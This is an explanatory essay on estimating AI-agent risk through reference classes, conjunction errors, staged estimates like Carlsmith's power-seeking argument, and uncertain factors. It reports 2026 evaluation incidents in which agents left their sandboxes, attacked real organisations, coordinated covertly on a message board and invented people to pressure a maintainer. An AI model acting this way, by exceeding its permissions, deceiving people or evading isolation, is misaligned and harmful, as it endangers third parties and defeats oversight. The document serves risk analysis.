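Using 1 in a million from the spies, or 1 in 175 million from the pilots, as the starting figure for an AI agent runs into the reference class problem, which is that everything belongs to many classes at once. The Germanwings co-pilot was an airline pilot, a European airline pilot, and an airline pilot with a history of severe depression. The rate of deliberate crashes may differ between these classes, and in the class containing only him it is 100%. Statistics can supply a rate for any class with enough members, but they don't show which class to use.

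The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem arises in some form for every serious account of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, though people often think it affects only those that define probability as a frequency. He thinks the accounts that escape the problem are too uninformative to guide anybody. He proposes to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. The probability that a pilot will crash is then always relative to a condition, such as his being an airline pilot, or his being an airline pilot with a certain medical history, and these probabilities can differ without contradiction. In the notation P(A | B), the reference class is B, and an assessor who accepts Hájek's proposal still has to decide which B to act on.

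A useful reference class resembles the case in whatever affects the outcome and has enough members to yield a rate. These requirements conflict, because each similarity required of the members makes the class smaller. For a harmful act by an AI agent, the three-factor formula implies that the members should be able to do the act, have had the opportunity, and have faced similar pressure to do it.

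Earlier AI models are a poor reference class for a model that can break into a company's network, even though they are the same kind of thing and people have used them billions of times. Most of them could not have broken in if they had tried, so their clean record is weak evidence about a model that could. Similarly, the rate at which passengers crash aircraft is a poor guide to the risk from pilots, because passengers don't control the aircraft.

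Bayes' rule makes the point precise. Suppose an assessor is unsure whether a family of models attempts some harmful act in 1 of 100 opportunities or in 1 of a million, and her records show only completed harms. She looks at 1,000 opportunities and finds no completed harms.

- If the models always fail at the act, a clean record was certain whichever propensity they have. The evidence leaves her odds exactly where they were.
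- If 1% of attempts succeed, a clean record has a probability of about 90% under the high propensity and nearly 100% under the low one. Her odds shift by a factor of 1.1.
- If half of attempts succeed, a clean record has a probability of 0.7% under the high propensity. Her odds shift towards the low one by a factor of about 150.

This assumes that propensity stays the same from one model to the next, which is a separate question. She could learn more from records of failed attempts, but a weak system may also make no attempt because it never notices the opportunity.

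The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has described making this kind of mistake. It used to give agents open internet access during tests of hacking ability. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of model and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. In July 2026 some of its agents used the access to target real people.

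The main argument for using human insiders as a reference class is that they have both the ability and the opportunity to do harm. Their motives are different, though, since a spy may want money or a pilot may want to die, while AISI says its agents acted to finish the exercise they had been set. A closer human comparison would be the rate at which penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, attack someone who is not a client.

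Applying a rate taken from pilots or spies to copies of a model also means assuming that the copies act nearly independently. Suppose each of a million people has an independent 1 in a million chance of committing some crime this year. The expected number of crimes is one, and the probability of at least one is 63%. Now suppose there are a million copies of one model, and a 1 in a million chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy commit the crime. The expected number is still one, but the probability of any crime is now 1 in a million, and if it happens there will be a million of them. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, since copies share their weights but work on different tasks.

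The third reference class is reported incidents, which come from AI systems that were able to do harm and did. They match the case better than the other two classes, but they don't give a rate on their own because they leave out the systems that were able to do harm and didn't.

### What the 2026 incidents are rates of

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The institute had been running one hacking challenge on seven models, for a total of 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. In the worst sequence of actions, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer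 refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten of the 122 runs (8%) included at least one such action. The average number of actions per run, 19 divided by 122, is a poor guide here because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The 8% also averages over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs between them, but that is far too few runs to show that their rate is low, and the count doesn't show whether those models were unable or unwilling to take such actions.

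The conditions were unusual in other ways. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved many more agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit evaluator. They report in *Brief independent investigation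 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Seven hundred in 1,200 is 58%, but the same report supports two other equally correct figures. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. And if "tens of thousands" meant 30,000, a little over 2% of all launched agents took part. The 2% figure is low mainly because most agents never found the board, so it combines the chance of finding the board with the chance of then joining the attack. The 90% figure is the closest to a propensity to join, since those agents were present and knew what was going on. The 58% figure is in between because some of the 1,200 may have finished before the attack began.

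None of the three figures measures how often a batch of agents will attack an outside company. The agents recruited and instructed one another, and Wijk and colleagues report that the attack accelerated after one agent found working credentials and later a way in. The 700 agents are therefore closer to one event than to 700, and the denominator for estimating how often such attacks happen is the number of comparable experiments. The figures also don't describe a product that anyone can buy. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

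Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The breaches occurred in 6 of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500.

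Later figures have replaced those from the July search, which missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and reports no further cases as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The rate has fallen by a factor of nearly 3,000 since July, even though the number of known breaches rose, because the wider search added so many harmless transcripts to the denominator.

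The search is also a real example of a broad test for a rare condition. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Only 7 of them belonged to the known incidents, so a flagged transcript had about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of belonging to one.

Propensity should be estimated only from runs in which a model had an open connection and could not easily finish the exercise by the intended route. Anthropic has since built a simulation of this situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% figure means for the real world.

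| Source | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs of one challenge, seven models | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 runs | 43 runs | 21% |
| Wijk and colleagues | about 700 agents in the attack | about 1,200 on the message board | 58% |
| Wijk and colleagues | agents that joined the attack | 533 already on the board | over 90% |
| Anthropic, July | 6 runs with a breach | 141,006 runs reviewed | 1 in 23,500 |
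| Anthropic, later | 7 runs with a breach | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic, simulation | severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 | runs of the simulated exercise | about 80% |

Someone could quote the last row to alarm an audience or the row above it to calm them.

All of these rates come from tests without the safeguards that customers get. Defense One (2026) quotes a company statement, apparently OpenAI's, that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions of the production version of ChatGPT. That may well be true, but we can't calculate a rate for ChatGPT from it without the starting rate. Dividing AISI's 8% by 100 would also be wrong, because that figure comes from other models on another task.

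Incident databases cannot supply the missing base rate. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, dates the breaches to between April and July, but a case from January was found later. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. If the company had not searched its own records, those breaches would probably not be in any database. Reports also come in bursts. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), two testing organisations announced new cases on 4 August. A burst may mean that agents are misbehaving more often, or only that more people have started to check.

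A company that deploys an agent can get a usable rate more easily than an outsider can. It can log every task in which the agent held a permission it could have misused, note whether the task was going well or badly, and keep the records of uneventful tasks.

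## Conjunction errors and estimates built from stages

A company can log tasks only for harms that have had a chance to happen. For other harms, assessors usually imagine how the harm would come about. They may estimate the probability of the whole scenario at once, or split it into stages, give each stage a probability and multiply. People make predictable mistakes with both methods, which can make an estimate too high or too low.

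### Linda and the forecasters

The probability that A and B are both true can never be higher than the probability that A is true. This follows from the chain rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), because P(B | A) is at most 1. Judging A and B together to be more probable than A is a conjunction error.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

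Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by resemblance. Linda's description sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits it better than "bank teller" does. When the experimenters left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

Another explanation is that the students misunderstood the question. Next to the longer statement, "Linda is a bank teller" may suggest that she is not a feminist, and in everyday speech "probable" can mean little more than "plausible". To test the first idea, the experimenters asked 119 other students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still gave the longer one the higher rating. To test the second, they avoided the word "probable" and asked students to choose between two bets on a die with four green faces and two red ones. One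 bet paid $25 if the sequence red-green-red-red-red came up in 20 rolls, and the other paid $25 if the same sequence came up with an extra green in front. The second bet can't win unless the first does too, but its sequence has a larger share of green and so looks more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second bet.

Expertise did not reliably prevent the error. Practising doctors ranked the symptoms that a patient was likely to have, and on average 91% of them ranked an unusual symptom as less likely than the same symptom combined with a typical one. Training in statistics helped when the experimenters made the comparison obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error in the rating version of the Linda problem.

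In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so participants gave the more detailed forecast more than three times the probability.

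Unlike people who made the error in the Linda problem, these forecasters did not contradict themselves, because each saw only one of the questions. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a cause that the others had not thought of, which would be a good reason to give a higher estimate. In that case, the 0.14% was too low because the first group had overlooked Poland. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which one was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both possibilities, saying that people overestimate events that fit a familiar picture, underestimate events that do not, or do both.

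### Asking how many

Tversky and Kahneman also found wordings that reduce the error. They told students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher percentage for the second group. When they instead described a survey of 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25%. When they also asked how many were over 55, it fell to 11%.

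Gigerenzer, whose objections to the engineers and lawyers experiment appear above, later used results like these to make a wider criticism. He argued that asking for frequencies could make many supposed biases disappear, including the conjunction error, base-rate neglect and overconfidence. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, reviews the 1996 dispute between Gigerenzer and the other two. Collins is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's own research programme, but much less so to his attempt to overturn the earlier findings.

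On either view, it is safer for an assessor to ask for counts than for probabilities, for example "How many of 1,000 firms that install this agent will lose a database, and how many will lose one after a credential fails?" Asking for counts doesn't prevent every error, since a quarter of the students still got the survey wrong when they thought about 100 men.

### Detail in stories about AI

A motive is an especially persuasive detail. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students read about John P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the likelihood of several conclusions a police investigation might reach. One group's list included the statement that he had killed one of his employees, and the other group's version added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The second group ranked the killing as more likely, although the statement without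 a motive also covers killing for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely on its own and does not come to mind immediately.

Many stories about harmful AI supply just such a motive. Compare these two forecasts:

- An AI agent will delete a firm's customer records this year.
- During an overnight migration a password will expire, and an AI agent will find an administrator's token in an old file, use it to get past the obstacle and delete the firm's customer records.

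The second is a better story, and a reader can picture every step of it. But suppose the first has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If 30% of such deletions happen during overnight migrations, 40% of those follow an expired password and half of those involve a token from an old file, the second has a probability of

0.001 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.00006

or 6 in 100,000. The added detail has cut the probability by a factor of about 17. It has its uses all the same, because it tells the firm to look for tokens in old files. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way of assigning probabilities.

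Reassuring stories have the same weakness. Suppose someone says that the developers will notice the first signs of trouble, find the cause, fix it in time and persuade every customer to install the fix. If each step has a 90% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeed, the whole story has about a 66% chance of coming true. Tversky and Kahneman single out the successful execution of a plan as the kind of outcome that seems too probable when presented as a scenario, because it consists of a sequence of likely steps. A plan can fail in many ways, each of which is unlikely and makes a less convincing story than success.

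### Routes that nobody lists

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a tree for a car that fails to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, which had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. A second group saw the tree with three of the branches missing.

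The cars that belonged under the missing branches should have been counted under "all other problems". To use invented figures, if the full tree has 8 cars there and 40 under the three branches that the experimenters remove, the shorter tree should have 48 there. Both the mechanics and college students were largely insensitive to what the experimenters had left out. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important.

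Support theory gives a general account of such results. In Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

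s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways in which A could happen usually increases its support. Suppose "the agent causes an outage by accident" has a support of 4 and the alternative has 16, which gives 4/20, or 20%. Someone rewrites the first description as "the agent causes an outage through a mistaken command, a faulty update or some other accident". If the three parts have supports of 3, 2 and 1, the judged probability becomes 6/22, or 27%, although the event is the same. Listing the ways in which the outage could be avoided would lower the judged probability instead. The effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies.

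An assessor's list of routes to harm therefore strongly influences the result. If a risk register covers misuse, hacking and mistaken commands, its readers will tend to assign too little probability to "other". Listing more routes may correct that, or it may lead readers to count the same danger several times under different names. The experiments show that the wording matters, but they can't show which wording gives the right answer for AI.

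### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Splitting a story into stages can make the total estimate too low. It seems to guard against conjunction errors, because it shows how much each added condition lowers the total, but underestimates at each stage compound. Ten stages at 80% each give a total of 0.8^10, or 11%. If the right figure for each stage was 95%, the total should have been 60%.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known staged estimate of catastrophe from AI. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. The argument has six premises, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

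| By 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
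| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, and for most he says why the premise might fail. He leaves a 20% chance that the second premise is false, because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning in the relevant sense. On the third, he thinks training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that few systems may have the particular incentives to fake good behaviour. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but doubts that every developer would heed them. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the loss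 of all human control.

Only part of this product concerns the propensity of AI systems. The third and fourth premises come closest to measuring it, and their product is 0.4 × 0.65, or 26%. But that figure also depends on which systems companies choose to deploy.

The first premise is a forecast of technical progress. A reader who wants to know how dangerous such systems would be if people could build them should leave it out:

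0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08

So the same numbers give about 8% conditional on the capability being feasible by 2070. Two people could agree on the 8% and still disagree about the 5%, because one expects slower progress.

Carlsmith regarded his numbers as unstable. His total ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he gave only the new total. Modest changes to the premises would be enough to produce this increase, since raising both of the 40% premises to 56% brings the product to 10%.

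He also warned that his six premises give only a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because one could occur without all six being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacked one of the three properties might still seek power. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases.

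To check whether the number of stages affected his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, though he admits that it does little to rule out bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Yudkowsky's account, which identifies three problems. People do not update enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened. They forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, so not every stage listed has to occur. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding enough stages can push the overall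 probability towards zero.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 90% and someone divides it into ten equal stages. Each stage would need a probability of about 99% for the product to be right. Few people will write 99% beside ten uncertain claims in a row. If they write 90% for each, which already sounds confident, they get about 35%.

The chain rule is valid for any number of stages, so an estimate isn't wrong just because it has many. Carlsmith points out that some things really do require many conditions, and that an argument with few premises may just leave them unstated. To fault a multi-stage estimate, a critic has to find a stage that the outcome doesn't need, or a probability that isn't conditioned on the earlier stages.

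An estimate built from stages can miss other routes to the same harm. Suppose an agent can delete a database only if a credential fails, it searches for another one and it finds a token that permits deletion. Multiplying the probabilities of these stages by the chance that the agent then issues a deletion command gives the correct probability of deletion. If some customers also give the agent permission to delete as part of its normal work, the product covers only one route, and the assessor must add the probabilities of the others and subtract any overlap.

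Bad conditioning is harder to notice, and it can do as much damage. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that advanced AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each of five stages on the way to a disaster has a 90% chance. If they are not, each has a 30% chance. She can't tell in advance which world she is in, so she gives every stage the average of 60%, and her total is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If the stages are independent within each world, the correct total is

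0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.3^5 ≈ 0.30

Her mistake was to use 60% for every stage. If the first stage happens, that is evidence that systems are hard to control, so the second is more likely than it looked at the start. The correct probabilities for the five stages, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. By the fifth, she should have changed her mind about how hard systems are to control, which is difficult to do when she is only imagining that the earlier stages happened.

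Conditioning on earlier stages can raise or lower the probabilities of later ones. In Carlsmith's argument, a system having done $1 trillion of damage would be evidence that control had failed badly, which raises the probability of further harm, but it would also give governments a strong reason to act, which lowers it. An assessor has to decide which effect is larger.

### Lists of alternative routes

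The same reluctance to write extreme numbers can exaggerate a risk. Suppose someone lists ten ways in which an agent could cause a serious loss this year and gives each a cautious-looking 10%. If the ten are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been a little under 10%. Harms gives a more extreme example. To survive a century of superintelligent AI, humanity must survive the first year, then the second, and so on. If an assessor knows nothing specific about any given year and puts the chance of surviving each one at 99%, the chance of surviving all 100 is about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe.

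The claim that nothing will go wrong is also a chain of stages, because every possible failure has to be avoided. A critic who says that developers must solve 20 separate problems, and that nobody should expect 20 successes in a row, may be overestimating the chance of disaster through the multiple-stage fallacy, because a developer who has solved the first 19 has probably learned something that helps with the last.

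The probability of a serious loss also depends on how the routes to it overlap. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 10% chance of occurring in a given year. If they all depend on one badly chosen permission and always occur together, the chance that at least one occurs is 10%. If no two can occur in the same year, that chance is 100%. An assessor who doesn't know how the routes are connected can therefore conclude only that the total lies between 10% and 100%.

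### Five stages in a book review

Harms quoted Yudkowsky's account in the course of a dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower humanity at 2.6%. He reached this figure by listing five ways in which humanity might escape:

- There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents.
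- If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough.
- If it does not, there is a 70% chance that researchers find better methods in time.
- If they fail, there is a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down.
- If that fails too, there is a 20% chance that the systems are unable to defeat humanity.

Multiplying the chances that each escape fails gives

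0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Bentham's Bulldog knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and denied that he was committing it. He said he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier escapes had failed. He contrasted this with a staged argument about Donald Trump's political chances, in which a candidate who had got through the first three stages would very likely get through the rest. He also noted that people can make the opposite error by forgetting to multiply. With an estimate of 2.6%, he still called the situation very dire and encouraged readers to work on AI alignment.

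Harms replied that calling a number conditional does not make it so. His most specific charge is double counting. The second escape relies on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for behaviour its trainers want. Bentham's Bulldog again lists the ability to direct a system's drives through reinforcement learning among his reasons for optimism about the third escape, but that escape matters only if such training has already failed. Similarly, if researchers catch a system plotting and this leads people to shut it down, the benefit should count towards the fourth escape and not also towards the third.

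How much this matters depends on how likely each escape still looks once the repeated reasons are removed. If the chance that researchers find better methods in time falls from 70% to 40%, the total doubles to 5.2%. Harms suggests merging the second and third escapes into one with a 91% chance of success. The product stays the same, since the chance that both escapes fail is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but the claim becomes easier to judge. A reader who would accept two claims of 70% may well hesitate to accept that developers have a 91% chance of making superintelligent agents safe.

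(Harms later added that Bentham's Bulldog may have meant ordinary alignment methods in general when he referred to training from human feedback, and that some of his criticism may then fail. The broader reading would help with some objections, but it would leave even fewer untried methods for the third escape.)

Harms also says that the five stages leave out other routes to disaster. Competition might gradually push people out of power, or one dangerous system might succeed even though most systems are safe. Deliberate misuse is another route, but Bentham's Bulldog had counted it separately, at 8%, so his 2.6% was not his total for catastrophe from AI.

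The complaint about middling probabilities is harder to assess, because 70% may be what Bentham's Bulldog actually believes. To show that that figure is wrong, Harms has to argue about AI rather than arithmetic. He says, for example, that rewarding a system for human approval teaches it to tell people what they want to hear. Someone who rejects that argument could correct the double counting and still end up with a low estimate.

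The 2.6% is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. Bentham's Bulldog put no date on his estimate, while Carlsmith's runs to 2070. Bentham's Bulldog also counts a possible worldwide ban among the reasons such systems might never be built. Harms objects that this makes the risk look small because people might take it seriously enough to stop. If somebody does build the systems, Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give a risk of 2.9%.

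### Checking a staged estimate

Suppose a firm wants to know how likely its coding agent is to permanently destroy a customer's data this year. Its staff estimate that a credential will fail at some point (90%), that the agent will look for its own way around the problem (50%), that it will find a token permitting deletion (20%), that it will then delete the data (10%), and that the backups will also fail (30%). The product is 0.27%, or 27 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but a reader can apply the same checks to any estimate of this kind.

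- Ask what the product measures. This one covers only losses that begin with a failed credential. If agents that have permission to delete as part of their normal work add another 50 in 10,000, the total is about 77.
- Imagine each stage as if the earlier ones had just happened. The staff may have taken their 30% from the general failure rate of backups. But the agent is now holding a token that was powerful enough to delete the live data, and the same token may reach the backups, as happened at PocketOS. If 80% is a better figure, the original route gives 72 in 10,000 instead of 27.
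- Look for reasons that appear twice. Perhaps the staff chose 50% because the developers trained the agent to ask for help when it is stuck, and 10% because the developers trained it to ask before deleting anything. By the later stage the agent has already ignored its training once, so the training is weaker evidence that it will ask next time.
- Merge some stages and estimate again. The three middle stages imply that 1% of agents that meet a failed credential go on to delete data. If the staff would have said 5% when asked directly, they should find out why before they choose either number.
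- Turn the estimate round and count the cases in which nothing happens. Of 10,000 such firms, 1,000 never have a failed credential. In 4,500 the agent does not look for its own fix, in 3,600 it looks but finds no suitable token, in 810 it finds one and deletes nothing, and in 63 the backups save the data. Most of the safety in this estimate comes from the 4,500 and the 3,600, and the firm can test the second of these by searching its own systems for tokens.

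## Multiplying factors that are uncertain

The firm's staff put one number beside each stage. They wrote 10% for the chance that an agent holding a suitable token deletes the data, but if pressed, they might admit it could be 1% or 60%. When several factors could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more, the product of the best guesses doesn't show how widely the answer could vary. The product also depends heavily on what kind of best guess people wrote down.

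### Three factors with two possible values

Suppose the probability of a serious loss this year is the product of three factors, and each factor is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. If the factors are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations.

| Factors equal to 0.5 | Number of combinations | Probability of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 12.5% |
| Two | 3 | 0.25% |
| One | 3 | 0.005% |
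| None | 1 | 0.0001% |

The mean is

(12.5% + 3 × 0.25% + 3 × 0.005% + 0.0001%) / 8 ≈ 1.7%

None of the eight combinations is close to 1.7%. Seven give 0.25% or less, and the one in which all three factors are high contributes 94% of the mean.

An assessor who has to give a single probability of a loss should still say 1.7%, since a 1 in 8 chance of facing a 12.5% risk alone contributes about 1.6%. But people who hear only that number may prepare badly. Suppose 800 firms run the same agent, so the three factors are the same for all of them. There is a 7 in 8 chance that the firms should expect two losses or fewer between them, and a 1 in 8 chance that they should expect 100. An insurer who set aside money for the average of 13 losses would usually have far too much, and occasionally far too little.

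If the assessor wants one best guess per factor, she could use 0.255, halfway between the two values, and the product would again be 1.7%. People who think in powers of ten may instead prefer the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it is about 0.07, and three such factors multiply to 0.035%. That fairly describes a middling case, but it understates the probability of a loss by a factor of nearly 50.

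Now suppose the factors rise and fall together, perhaps because careless management gives an agent too many permissions, lets it develop bad habits and leaves nobody watching. Then all three are 0.5 or all three are 0.01, and the mean is

(12.5% + 0.0001%) / 2 ≈ 6.3%

Each factor on its own is as uncertain as before, but the probability of a loss has nearly quadrupled. Dependence can also lower it. If either one or two of the three factors are high, with every such combination equally likely, the mean is about 0.13%. The geometric mean of the product is 0.035% in all three cases, so it does not reflect how the factors depend on each other.

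The assessor therefore has to report the typical case, the mean and what she assumed about dependence. She might write: "We put the probability of a loss at 1.7% if the factors are independent and 6.3% if they move together. If they are independent, the probability is most likely 0.25% or less, but there is a one in eight chance that it is 12.5%."

### "Dissolving" the risk of catastrophe

A health economist applied this kind of reasoning to AI catastrophe in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. The fund had estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and had given 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction.

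One survey used the premises of Carlsmith's estimate as questions. It took the invention of AGI as given and excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. The average probabilities ranged from 57% that misbehaving systems would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity to 97% that there would be strong incentives to build and use AGI. The six averages multiply to 18.7%.

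Next, the author borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one person's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the products was 1.6%. About 51% of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at or above 50%. The author concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

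The products cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the total there. Varying each of Carlsmith's own estimates by no more than 1% instead removed nearly all the spread. The effect therefore comes from how much the respondents disagree, not from multiplication alone.

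Almost all of the drop in estimated risk from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from switching to a geometric mean, so I don't think it shows that a proper treatment of uncertainty cuts the risk that much. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so resampling should leave the mean close to where it started. The author acknowledges that the simple mean stays near the fund's figure, at perhaps 15%.

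The author leaves open whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. The simple mean is the better guide to how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, as a comparison with the Fermi paradox shows. The essay quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines God tossing a coin to decide whether to make 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, which is misleading if we want to know whether aliens exist, because there is a 50% chance that we are alone. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability, so a coin toss between a 30% risk of catastrophe and no risk is a 15% risk.

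Some forecasters use geometric averages to pool several people's answers to one question, partly to stop a single very high answer from dominating. This is reasonable in some settings, though it gives very low answers a lot of weight. But each of the 5,000 products combines the opinions of up to six people, so most of them are not any one person's answer.

Mixing people's answers also removes any correlation between them. Someone who thinks it is hard to give an AI system the right goals may also think it is hard to contain one with the wrong goals, and the two difficulties may be correlated in reality. The author calls the method "incredibly brittle" when factors are correlated, and did not manage to correct for this. When asked directly for the overall probability of catastrophe, respondents gave an average of 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying. Positive dependence would produce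 a gap in that direction, although people may also just be inconsistent.

The essay's claim that a low-risk world is more likely than not is fragile, even by its own analysis. Only about 35% to 40% of the products fell below 3% when the author used either the self-described experts alone or an adjusted set of estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers. The author also accepts that the weakest part of the argument may be treating a survey of people who worry about AI as a reliable distribution of the risk.

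The essay's practical advice is better supported. The author wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and considers the question of containment especially informative. The three-factor example supports this. If the factors are independent, learning that one of them is 0.01 cuts the mean from 1.7% to 0.07%, and learning that it is 0.5 raises the mean to 3.3%. If they move together, measuring one also reveals the other two.

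### Cyberattacks in six steps

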